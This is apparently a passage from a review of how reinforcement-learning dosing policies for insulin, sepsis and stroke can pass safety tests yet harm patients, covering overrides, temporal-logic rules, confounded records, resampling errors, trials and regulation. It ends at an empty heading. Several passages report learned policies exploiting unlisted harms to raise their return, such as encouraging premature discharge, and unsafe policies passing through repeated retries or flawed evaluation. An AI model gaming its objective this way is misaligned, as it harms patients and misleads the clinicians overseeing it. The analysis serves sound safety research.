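*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows more clearly what an override contributes, because it runs the same policies with and without one. Each policy learned from one simulated patient, and the researchers then tested it for a week on nine others. The table shows three of the eight learners in type 1 diabetes, and all three had learned under a limit on harm.

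| Learner | Override | Time in range (%) | Low events (%) | High events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| CPO | Forecasts | 86.9 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 73.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| PPO-Lag | Forecasts | 85.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PCPO | None | 34.6 | 7.6 | 36.7 |
| PCPO | Fixed rules | 34.3 | 4.0 | 39.1 |
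| PCPO | Forecasts | 34.9 | 6.2 | 36.9 |

The fixed rules imitate pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low. They removed most of the low-glucose events for PPO-Lag and CPO, but high-glucose events rose about sevenfold with PPO-Lag and even more with CPO. Both policies did worse than with no override on a combined index of the risks from low and high glucose.

The paper attributes this partly to blocking insulin based only on the current glucose reading. The same rules also gave extra insulin for high glucose and recommended food for low glucose. A large insulin correction could cause a low, the food then caused a high, and the cycle started again. The results are a reason to be cautious about fixed rules that both raise and lower glucose, but they don't show what suspending insulin without the other rules would do.

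The other override forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the doses the policy is most likely to choose. It makes a dose less likely if predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises too high. For CPO and PPO-Lag, this worked better than the fixed rules. But it can only choose among the policy's most likely doses, and it did almost nothing for PCPO, whose policy was poor to begin with.

The forecasting override makes a dangerous dose less likely, but the policy can still choose it. The designers switched the forecasts off when glucose was between 60 and 80, because small sensor errors in that range made the override recommend food repeatedly. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrate. The simulator separately blocks mealtime insulin below 70, which covers part of the range where the forecasts are off.

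The paper proves that a permitted dose keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL during the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α, provided the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α. This margin of 10 is the gap between the override's threshold of 80 and the true limit of 70. But in new patients with type 1 diabetes, the average forecast error was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. Some of those errors were harmless because the forecast was too low, but a margin of 10 still looks too small for α to be low, especially in children.

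### Rules about time

Clinicians often want a rule about timing as well as size, such as "if glucose falls below 70, insulin stops within five minutes". Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules that lets a program check them against a recorded or simulated trace. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) introduces its main symbols, which include □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", with an optional time interval. If g is glucose, u is the insulin rate and times are in minutes, the rule becomes

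□ (g < 70 → ◇[0,5] u = 0)

This means that whenever glucose is below 70, the insulin rate is zero at some moment in the next five minutes.

Written this way, the rule turns out to be weaker than the clinician intended. A pump that paused for one second every five minutes would satisfy it while still delivering almost all of its insulin. If she wants insulin to stay off for half an hour, the formula has to include that:

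□ (g < 70 → ◇[0,5] □[0,30] u = 0)

A program can also calculate the margin by which a trace satisfies or breaks a formula, called its robustness. For the rule "glucose is always between 70 and 180 mg/dL", a day with a lowest reading of 76 and a highest of 165 has a robustness of 6, because it came within 6 mg/dL of breaking the rule. A day with a reading of 60 has a robustness of −10 or lower. Reversing the sign turns robustness into a harm measure, which a clinician could limit like any other.

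Few patients keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL all day, so a rule that they must "always" do so would fail nearly everyone. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds a symbol for the total time a condition holds, which can express the consensus target of less than 4% of the day below 70. With a reading every five minutes, the target allows at most 11 low readings out of 288. Software can sometimes tell before the day ends whether a patient will meet the target. For example, a patient who has had 3 low readings and has only 8 readings left can't exceed 11.

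Time rules can also show that a drug isn't working as the dosing software predicts. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) describes a monitor for hospital robots that checks whether a medicine's expected effect appears within a set time after the patient takes it. A similar rule for vasopressors might require blood pressure to rise within ten minutes of a dose increase. If the pressure doesn't rise, the line may be kinked, and a policy that kept raising the dose could cause a dangerous surge when someone straightened the line.

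Engineers use such formulas to test artificial pancreas software before anyone wears it. One approach, falsification, searches through combinations of meals, sensor errors and other conditions for the trace with the lowest robustness. If that robustness is negative, the software breaks the rule under those conditions. Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues applied falsification to an insulin controller in *Model-based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, which *Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) cites.

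Another approach estimates how often the software meets the rule across many patients. *SENTIL* (2026) tests a model of an insulin pump on 30 simulated people, using 1,000 runs that vary insulin sensitivity, body weight, sensor noise and four other characteristics. To meet the safety rule throughout the tested range, the engineers reduced the controller's response to high glucose from 0.05 to 0.038 units per mg/dL. When glucose is 100 mg/dL above target, this lowers the response from 5 units to 3.8.

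A weaker dosing response may leave glucose high for longer. The simulated test also covers only the variation the engineers included. Even 1,000 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, and a patient outside the simulated range could do much worse.

### How a rule can hide a poor policy

PCPO kept simulated patients in range only about a third of the time, yet the fixed rules nearly halved its low events. A clinician who monitored only lows would have seen a clear improvement, even though the policy was unfit for use.

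Good overall results can also hide the problem. Zhao and colleagues report a simulated adolescent who spent 99% of the time in range. On one day, this patient's insulin stopped at around 7 p.m., which they attribute to excessive doses earlier. They present the day as evidence that the policy had learned the patient's glucose patterns and didn't rely solely on the correction module. That may be true of the rest of the day, but in the evening the module had to stop the insulin because the policy had given too much.

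The software should record both the dose the policy proposed and the dose the patient received, to show how often a rule changes the dose. A rule that changes one dose in a thousand catches rare errors, but if it changes one in three, either the policy is poor or the rule is too strict, and someone should find out which. A rule that uses the same glucose sensor as the policy also fails when the sensor does, while a fixed maximum dose keeps working.

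The designer should also run any safety test on the policy together with its cap or override rule, because the two together determine the dose the patient receives. Suppose a policy proposes 9, 10, 11 and 12 units with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cap of 10, the patient gets 10 units with probability 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. An estimate of harm that weights patient histories by how likely the new policy is to give each dose has to use 0.6 for the 10-unit doses. If it uses 0.3, those histories get half the weight they should, and the estimate may understate the harm from the dose this patient would receive most often.

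## How a policy can meet its limits and still harm patients

A policy can pass its safety test, stay within its dose cap and still harm patients. The clinician may have left a harm off the list of outcomes to avoid, or the records used in the test may misrepresent what the policy does.

### Harms that nobody listed

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a safety test does not protect against harms the user never considered. The learner can even make such harms worse if that raises the return, as happened with high glucose in the insulin experiment.

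Zhao points out that a reward for short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. If the clinician has limited only deaths in hospital, the death of a patient who was sent home too early and died there does not count toward the limit, and the shorter stay increases the policy's return.

The test doesn't check for unlisted harms, so someone has to look for them. Before accepting a policy, the team can compare it with the baseline on every outcome in the records, including those without a limit. The team can also limit more harms from the start. If ten limits share a δ of 0.05 equally, each gets 0.005, and the margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows by only about a third, because √(ln 200 / ln 20) is about 1.33. The larger drawback is that a candidate must pass ten tests instead of one, so the learner will more often find no solution.

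Some harms never appear in the records, such as when a patient falls at home while their blood sugar is low. The team can learn about these only by asking patients and the people who look after them.

### Disasters too rare for the records

A policy can meet a limit on average harm and still cause a rare disaster, as the policy with one three-hour low did. A clinician who instead limits the disaster itself has to show that it is rare, and a run of good days is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

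Suppose a severe event has probability p each day, and the days are independent. The chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 180 days without an event, the true rate could still be 1 day in 60. Ruling out an event more frequent than once in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 event-free days, or more than eight years for one person. If a single event occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4,700 days.

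Drug researchers use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none of them had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected a few liver problems in such a population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Studies of sepsis deaths also need a comparison group, because some patients will die under any policy.

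A clinic could collect 3,000 days in a month by following 100 patients, but days from the same patient are not independent. If all the severe events happen to 2% of patients, there is a 13% chance that a group of 100 includes none of those patients. The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If only 150 of the 3,000 days came from patients with kidney failure, the upper bound on their rate of severe events is 1 day in 50.

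*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "no events" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients, and for how long. For example, a patient who takes her glucose sensor off at night will have no recorded lows at night, even if her glucose drops too low.

For events this rare, a dose cap is often more useful than a statistical limit because it doesn't depend on observing the event. The clinician can also limit a milder event that tends to come before the severe one, such as glucose below 54 mg/dL instead of a seizure. This helps only if a policy that makes the milder event less frequent also makes the severe one less frequent.

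### When doctors acted on something the records leave out

More data doesn't help if the records omit the reason for a dose. In this invented example, 2,000 patients received either a low or a high dose of a drug. The doctors could see who was severely ill, but the database didn't include severity.

| Dose | Less ill patients | Deaths among them | Severely ill patients | Deaths among them | Overall death rate |
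|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 60 (60%) | 10.5% |
| High | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 360 (40%) | 36.5% |

The high dose makes no difference to the less ill patients and saves one in five of the severely ill. But judged only by doses and results, the high dose would appear harmful, and a learner might recommend the low dose for everyone. It would estimate a death rate of 10.5% under that policy, compared with 23.5% under the doctors. With 1,000 patients on the low dose, the margin of error is under 2 percentage points, so the policy would easily pass a limit of "no more deaths than now". In fact, it would raise the death rate to 32.5%, the average of 5% for the less ill and 60% for the severely ill.

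Drawing the settings at random, as in the insulin experiment, avoids this problem. A team using hospital records can look for warning signs, such as an estimated benefit far larger than any known treatment provides, or a policy that departs from the doctors' doses mostly in the sickest patients.

Sensitivity analysis goes further. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the analyst assumes a limit on how much the unrecorded factors could matter and calculates the range of results consistent with it. In the example, nobody knows how the 1,000 high-dose patients would have done on the low dose. If their risk could be at most twice that of the recorded low-dose patients, the death rate under the new policy is between 10.5% and 15.8%, and the policy still looks safe. If their risk could be six times as high, the range extends to 36.8%. The policy does more harm than the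 doctors if the ratio is above about 3.5, and in this example it is 5.2. The ratio can't be calculated from the records, but a doctor who knows which patients get high doses may have a good idea of it.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that an evaluation can mislead even when the records include how ill patients were. The study used the records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals to learn which combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins to give. The reward was based on disability three months later, scored from 0 to 6, with a penalty for early deterioration. The learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101, a gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome without using treatment information, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The gain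 fell to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero.

In principle, subtracting such a prediction should lower both policies' scores equally. The gap between them shrank instead, so the original evaluation had probably not fully accounted for how ill patients were. The comparison is imperfect because only the first reward included an extra penalty for death. The subtraction may also have removed up to about a quarter of any real benefit. But even the original gain was only about 0.06 points on the disability scale.

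The original result had also passed a check called an E-value, which estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for a result. Rhee mainly objects that the E-value covers only unrecorded factors, and this bias came from the reward. The calculation also divides the gain by its standard error, so the E-value would rise with more patients even if the bias stayed the same.

A policy can also learn to undertreat patients by imitating doctors who deliberately reduce support for the dying. It could then withhold support from someone who looks just as ill but might recover. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines failures of this kind and reports that a standard error measure misses them. It proposes changing a patient's measurements in controlled ways and checking the policy's response against clinical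 guidelines. For example, a team could lower the blood pressure in a record and see whether the policy proposes less vasopressor, which would be obviously wrong. Passing this test wouldn't show that the policy's usual dose is right.

### Why sepsis records are a poor test of a new policy

Thomas and colleagues describe off-policy evaluation as the part of their learning algorithms most sensitive to the design of the experiment. Off-policy evaluation is especially weak in sepsis, where treatment takes many steps and a new policy may match the doctors' doses at every step for very few patients.

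Analysts measure this with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one history has a weight of 100 and 99 others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 3.9, so the 100 histories carry roughly as much information as four equally weighted ones.

Many learned policies always give the same dose to patients in the same recorded condition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) notes that the importance weights for such a policy go to zero if the doctor chose a different dose at any step. If agreement at each step were independent, a policy that agrees with doctors on 64% of decisions would match all 18 decisions of a three-day stay about once in 3,000 stays. The 2017 policy appeared to do better than the doctors, but that estimate often relied on the program's own model of patients. The paper says it cannot easily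 offer statistical guarantees.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four estimators on sepsis records, including two doubly robust ones. It concludes that all estimators of this family are unreliable for sepsis because so few histories receive any weight. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that combining importance sampling with a patient model doesn't remove the problem, because the combined estimate still uses the weights and its quality therefore depends on the effective sample size.

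The error can also make a dangerous policy look safe. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so their histories get weights near zero and their deaths barely affect the estimate. Suppose 90 of 100 patients are stable and all survive, while doctors treat the other 10, who are critically ill, and 5 of them die. If the policy matches the doctors on the 90 and withholds treatment from the 10, its estimated death rate is zero. If all 10 would die untreated, its true death rate is 10%, compared with 5% under the doctors.

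*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) is a reply by the AI Clinician's designers to criticism of their evaluation. They saw no indication that their policy favoured the least sick patients, and they defended their estimator as arguably the best then available, but they agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

Some researchers report agreement with doctors instead. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) says that a new learning method improves on the doctors' policy while "maintaining safety constraints". The paper's evidence includes 86% agreement with doctors in the last few steps of a stay and 64% overall. But the new method's vasopressor doses were further from the doctors' than those of the standard method it modified. Agreement also isn't evidence of safety, because a policy can agree with doctors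 when they leave low blood pressure untreated. Wanjari measured improvement with the learner's own value estimates. In the stroke study, Rhee found that estimates of this kind were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separately fitted evaluation model.

A team can reduce the shortage of matching histories by asking doctors how a patient would probably have done on a different dose. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds these judgements to the estimate. On a sepsis simulator, with 50 data sets of 1,000 patient histories each, the method generally worked well even when judgements were noisy or missing. However, those judgements came from calculated values rather than from doctors, and real doctors might share a mistaken belief about a dose.

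### Doses that nobody gave

If every patient in a given condition received the same dose, the records contain no evidence about any other dose in that condition. A patient whose calculator always gives 6 units for a 60-gram lunch could use it for ten years without learning what 8 units would do, and any estimate for 8 units comes from a model's assumptions.

In the stroke study, Rhee reports that 59% of patients left hospital on two antiplatelet drugs and only 2.5% on an anticoagulant alone. The effective sample size for the learned policy was 0.21% of the records, or about 94 patients if applied to all 44,894. Even if none of them had suffered a particular harm, by the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

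Hospitals that follow guidelines closely may have the least informative records. Rhee suggests avoiding importance sampling when the effective sample size is below 10% of the records. But a percentage alone can mislead, since 10% of a 50-patient data set is only five patients.

Collecting more records of the same practice won't help much. The clinic needs some variation in dosing, as in the insulin experiment, which drew doses at random each day from the physician's ranges. Random dosing is reasonable when the physician considers every dose in the range acceptable. Otherwise, the learner should exclude candidate policies that depend on doses without enough records.

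### How fixed time steps can distort the data

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning programs require data at regular time steps. Researchers therefore resample, or bin, the records by averaging them over fixed intervals, such as the four-hour blocks of the AI Clinician.

If a patient's glucose falls to 50 mg/dL at 10:20, a nurse might stop the insulin at 10:28. To avoid treating later readings as reasons for a dose, researchers may pair the average dose from 10:00 to 11:00 with the average glucose from 9:00 to 10:00. In the processed data, the nurse seems to have cut the insulin while glucose was normal, and the low appears afterwards. A program could learn that cutting insulin leads to lows.

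Averaging can also hide a harm. If the four readings in a block are 50, 95, 110 and 125, their average is 95. A harm measure that counts readings below 54 gives 1 before averaging and 0 afterwards, so a safety test on the averaged data would miss the low reading.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for these errors in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips. They found tens of thousands of cases in which staff had changed the insulin rate in response to a high or low reading, typically 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Even with one-hour blocks, resampling reversed the apparent order of the reading and the response in more than 70% of these cases, and longer blocks reversed more.

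They then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. They used 18 patients for training, 6 for choosing when to stop training and 6 for the final test. A competent but imperfect dosing program treated the training patients, changing the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. They made four versions of its records: the original, one divided into 10-minute decisions, and two averaged over 2-hour and 4-hour blocks. They trained three learners on each version, 50 times each, and ran the resulting policies in the simulator.

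Policies trained on the original records, with decisions every 10 minutes, performed best. Performance fell when the data were grouped into 2-hour blocks and fell further with 4-hour blocks. All the policies trained on 4-hour blocks did worse than the program that had produced the data, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Only policies trained on the original records consistently increased time in range and reduced the share of runs that ended early because of extreme glucose.

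The usual checks didn't reveal the problem. The researchers fitted a separate model to each version of the records to predict how well the policies learned from that version would do. The predictions were fairly accurate with the original records and the 10-minute version. With the averaged records, the predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the real ones.

The simulation may overstate the loss in a hospital. Real staff check a deteriorating patient sooner, whereas the simulation checked patients at random intervals and took only a few measurements from each. The policies trained on 4-hour blocks also had to make decisions every 10 minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours in the simulator, never every four hours. The loss might be smaller in a hospital that consulted such a policy every four hours, although the policy's training data would still contain the reversed causes.

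Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data and 45 relied solely on old records for evaluation. They recommend keeping the original times and using a learning method that accounts for the gaps between decisions. For example, if a reward arrives Δt time steps after a decision, the program multiplies it by γ^Δt instead of counting every gap as one step. A team that has to use fixed steps can at least calculate its harm measures from the original readings.

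Corrupted data can also defeat a safety test. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found that a couple of Seldonian methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted data points.

### Patients who change, and patients from somewhere else

A safety test applies to patients like those in the records. The invented example below shows how the same policy can meet a limit in one hospital and break it in another. The figures are severe lows per 100 days.

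| | Normal kidneys | Kidney failure | Hospital A (10% with kidney failure) | Hospital B (40% with kidney failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present dosing rule | 4 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| New policy | 2 | 12 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The policy passes in hospital A, where it halves the lows for most patients and doubles them for a few. In hospital B, it causes more lows than the current rule. It would also do so in hospital A if the share of patients with kidney failure rose above 25%.

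Splitting hospital A's records at random will not reveal this, because both parts contain the same mix of patients. Zhao therefore recommends splitting the records by hospital and by date. Setting a separate limit for each patient group gives stronger protection. The new policy would fail the limit for patients with kidney failure, and the clinic could keep the present rule for them. If the new policy does no worse than the present rule in every group, it also does no worse for any mix of those groups, provided that patients in each group respond to the drug in the same way in both hospitals.

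Future patients may differ from past ones. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) treats differences between hospitals, unrecorded reasons for treatment and thin data as connected problems, and argues that a reliable policy may need corrections for both the hospital differences and the unrecorded reasons. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether statistical bounds could allow for slight differences between future and past patients. Someone would still have to specify how large those differences might be.

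The policy can also cause the change. Zhao notes that users may learn to anticipate the system. A person who finds her new insulin doses too strong might start entering fewer grams of carbohydrate than she eats. Her calculator would then receive different information than it did during the test, and a later correction to its settings could leave her with too little insulin.

### Trying again until something passes

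When the learner finds no solution, the clinician may want to change the specification and try again. She might replace a severity score with time below 70, then count events below 54, then raise the ceiling. Each attempt, like each monthly run, gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass.

Suppose every candidate she tests is unsafe and has the full 5% chance of passing that a δ of 0.05 allows. If she makes ten independent tries, the chance that at least one passes is

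1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the tries are not independent, the chance can be as high as 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. It may be even higher if she chooses each specification after seeing how the last one failed on the same histories.

Changing the harm measure can also lead to a bad choice of policy, even without any statistical error. A policy that causes fewer but deeper lows may fail a limit on events below 54 and pass a limit on time below 70. It does meet the second limit, but patients still have the deep lows that the clinician first set out to prevent.

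She can avoid most of this by listing the specifications she is willing to accept, in order, before she sees any results. She can then divide δ among them and set aside some histories for a final test. Thomas and colleagues leave open how a learner should reuse its data over repeated runs. A hospital that buys a policy faces the same problem, but it is harder to see because the company may have tested ten versions and shown the hospital only the one that passed. The hospital should ask how many policies and specifications the company tried, and on which records.

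## Evidence to collect before the policy treats patients

A policy can pass every test on old records before any patient has received a dose from it, so the clinician still needs evidence from new patients. She should collect it in an order that rules out the worst policies before anyone depends on them.

Zhao arranges this evidence in six steps. The first is a clinically sensible statement of the problem. The next two establish whether the records can support a comparison and what they suggest about the policy's results. The last three are stress tests to find conditions in which the policy fails, prospective studies with new patients, and monitoring after launch.

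Zhao found that most healthcare research of this kind remains in the early stages of testing. Studies in intensive care usually learn from one or two databases and report estimated returns or agreement with doctors. The sepsis policies described earlier fit this pattern, since their designers tested them on records or in simulators. Zhao considers such work useful because it can rule out poor policies with few resources. Researchers go wrong when they describe a high estimated return as a clinical improvement.

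### Which harms each step can test

Zhao lists typical evidence for each of the six rungs but doesn't specify which results are good enough to pass, so a team could complete all six with a poor policy. The team should decide beforehand which results would make it stop. The table includes suggested stopping results for insulin.

| Step | Harms it can test | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
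| Old records | Unsafe doses, and harms common enough for a safety test | The policy fails its test, or two methods of estimation disagree about whether it meets a limit |
| Simulation | Dangers the team can stage, such as a missed meal or a faulty sensor | More severe lows than the baseline policy in any group of simulated patients |
| Silent running | Unsafe doses calculated from live data | The policy often proposes extra insulin shortly before a low |
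| Supervised trial | Common harms, and mistakes in using the policy | Low days reach a number set in advance, or a dose causes a serious injury |
| Randomised trial | Extra harm compared with the baseline policy | The upper bound on extra harm exceeds the agreed margin |
| Routine use | Rare harms, and changes in patients or practice | A harm exceeds its limit, and the patient returns to the baseline policy |

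Zhao argues that the evidence for a dosing policy should be stronger when the policy acts immediately and its effects are hard to reverse. A pump that changes insulin every five minutes therefore needs stronger evidence than an app that suggests a new dose once a week.

In the simulation step, the team can also vary the reward. If a slightly larger penalty for low blood sugar produces a very different policy, Zhao would treat that as a problem with the specification rather than pick the better-scoring version. The team should also report where the policy stops being acceptable, for example when a patient is 30% more sensitive to insulin than average.

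In silent running, the policy receives live measurements and calculates doses, but nobody sees or gives them. This can reveal faults that don't appear in tidy research data, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours late. Clinicians can also review every low that occurred during the silent period. If the policy would have given more insulin than the patient received in the hours before a low, it would probably have made that low worse. If it proposed extra insulin before 18 of 30 lows, that would be a good reason to stop, even if its average dose was lower than the clinicians'. However, silent running can't reveal new lows that the policy would have caused, because the patients didn't receive its doses.

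### How many days a trial needs

In a supervised trial, patients receive the policy's doses while a clinician checks them. Suppose the baseline policy causes a severe low on 4 days in 100, and 20 patients each use the new policy for 5 days. The team agrees to stop the trial if it sees 8 days with severe lows. If the new policy had the same rate of lows as the baseline and the days were independent, the trial would stop slightly less than 5% of the time. If the new policy doubled that rate, the trial would stop only about 55% of the time. A trial this small can catch a very dangerous policy, but it can't show that a policy causes no more lows than the baseline.

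A randomised trial, which assigns patients to the new policy or the baseline by chance, can come closer. It also avoids the bias that doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing treatments introduce into hospital records.

Such a trial needs far more data. Suppose the team wants to rule out a rise from 4 to 5 low days in 100. It accepts a 5% risk of passing a policy that raises the rate to 5 in 100, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is as safe as the baseline. Each group then needs about 4,750 days of data, or 53 patients for 90 days each. It would need more patients or days if days from the same patient are alike, as they tend to be.

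### Trials of insulin dosing software

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes taking one learned policy through several of these steps. The policy, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and was developed from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. Its training searched for doses that scored well in a learned model of patients' glucose while staying close to the doses doctors had given. Like the heart surgery reward, its reward gives every reading below 70 mg/dL the same score, −1, and the training had no separate limit on low glucose.

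| Step | Patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an expert panel's doses in past cases | 40 | Average difference of 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior |
| Blinded comparison with doctors' plans at another hospital | 45 | Experts preferred the policy's plan in 64% of comparisons |
| Review of live recommendations by doctors at the bedside | 20 | Doctors adopted 77.5% of plans at the second review |
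| Trial without a comparison group | 16 | Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL |

The 2022 trial lasted up to five days per patient. Time in range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. Nobody had a severe low, which the team defined as glucose under about 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help. But the trial had only 16 patients, so the true share of patients who would have a severe low could be as high as 17%.

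Average glucose fell by about 45 mg/dL. When calculating how many patients to recruit, the team appears to have assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin themselves would achieve the same reduction. The trial therefore doesn't show that the policy did better than ordinary hospital care. The patients also ate standard meals and had no scheduled exercise, so their glucose was easier to control than it would be at home. Wang and colleagues call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals.

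In a University of Virginia trial, researchers randomly assigned 30 people with type 2 diabetes to one of two ways of adjusting their insulin for 16 weeks, according to UVA Health. One group followed weekly advice from an algorithm that used a glucose sensor, and their time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%. The other group checked their own blood sugar, and their time in range rose from 50.2% to 55.3%. Some of the difference may have come from having the sensor. UVA Health gives no figures for low blood sugar, so a clinician can't tell whether the algorithm would meet a limit on it. UVA Health also doesn't say whether the algorithm learned its rules from records, so the result is weak evidence about learned policies.

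A trial can also deliberately test a foreseeable mistake. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a study of MiniMed Vivera, a new algorithm for automated insulin pumps. In it, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes spent three weeks announcing every meal to the pump, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing meals as they chose. Time in range was 82.3% with every meal announced and 73.8% with none. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% throughout. A clinician who has listed a forgotten meal announcement as a hazard can use this as direct evidence, although the volunteers already had well-controlled diabetes, and other people might do worse.

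### When doctors can reject a dose

Doctors in the Shanghai trial adopted 90.2% of the policy's recommendations and could reject any they thought unsafe. The trial therefore tested the policy and the doctors together. Its results might not hold if a hospital used the policy without a doctor's review, because the rejected doses may have been the dangerous ones. Zhao asks researchers to state when clinicians can override a policy and how the analysis treats those cases.

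Review also protects patients only while people keep checking carefully. Reviewers may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice with too little scrutiny. In the bedside study, doctors reviewed 40 plans, worked with the system for at least two weeks and then repeated the review. Wang and colleagues report that adoption increased by 31.25% and attribute this to growing trust. That trust may have been deserved, but the doctors were apparently reviewing the same plans again, so they may have become less critical. The study can't separate these explanations.

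Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommended doses are dangerous. Doctors who reject 98 of the 1,000, as they did in the trial, could catch all 20. If they come to reject only 10, at least 10 dangerous doses will reach patients. A team can measure this risk by adding unsafe doses to simulated cases and counting how many the doctors notice.

Constant warnings can also cause problems, because busy staff learn to dismiss them. Zhao recommends recording how the software presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and what happens when they disagree with it. When uncertainty is high, the software can withhold a recommendation and refer the patient to a doctor, which leaves fewer recommendations to check. A convincing on-screen explanation is not enough, because it may not reflect how the policy selected the dose.

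### What regulators require

*Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists the device-specific requirements, called special controls, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump to deliver them. The manufacturer must supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and a study showing that users can operate the device safely. The device must keep treatment safe if it loses contact with the sensor or pump. Where FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must also collect data after launch to look for rare harms.

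The special controls also require a traceability analysis, which is fairly close to the list of harms a clinician would write. The manufacturer must show that it has controlled every hazard and that each control works in the finished device. For example, if the hazard is a second dose taken too soon, the control might reduce that dose by the amount of insulin still active from the first. The test might simulate a patient who requests two doses within ten minutes.

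FDA does not ask for a numerical limit on harm, or anything like δ, in these controls. It repeatedly asks for evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". The label must describe how often severe lows and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study, but the order sets no maximum rate for either. A separate rule covers software that recommends insulin doses without delivering them. According to Innolitics' copy of that rule, *21 CFR 862.1358*, manufacturers must reduce the risk from remaining dosing errors "to a clinically acceptable level", which the rule doesn't define with a number.

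The amount of clinical evidence also varies, because a company can get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Control-IQ, the first controller of this type, had a six-month randomised trial with 168 people. Innolitics reports time in range as 71% with the controller and 59% with the comparison pump. Tidepool Loop was cleared by comparison with Control-IQ. Its evidence came from an observational study of 175 people, in which time in range rose from 62% to 70% over six months. According to Innolitics, FDA noted that these people didn't fully represent the general population and required another study after launch. DEKA Loop was cleared by comparison with Tidepool Loop, and Innolitics's account suggests that its evidence came mainly from simulated patients.

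Clearing one product by comparison with another may be reasonable when the two share an algorithm. This is harder to do for a learned policy, because retraining can change its doses in ways that a simulator does not detect.

A clinic may want to retrain a dosing policy every few months. In its letter clearing Tidepool Loop, FDA says a company must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which retraining could easily do. FDA can authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes and how it will test them. But FDA lists no authorised plan for Control-IQ+, cleared in April 2026, or for the Omnipod 6 algorithm, cleared that June.

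The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a measurable limit. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of high-risk systems, which include much medical software, to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. But the developers choose the thresholds, and these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

### Who sets the limits in twiist and MODI

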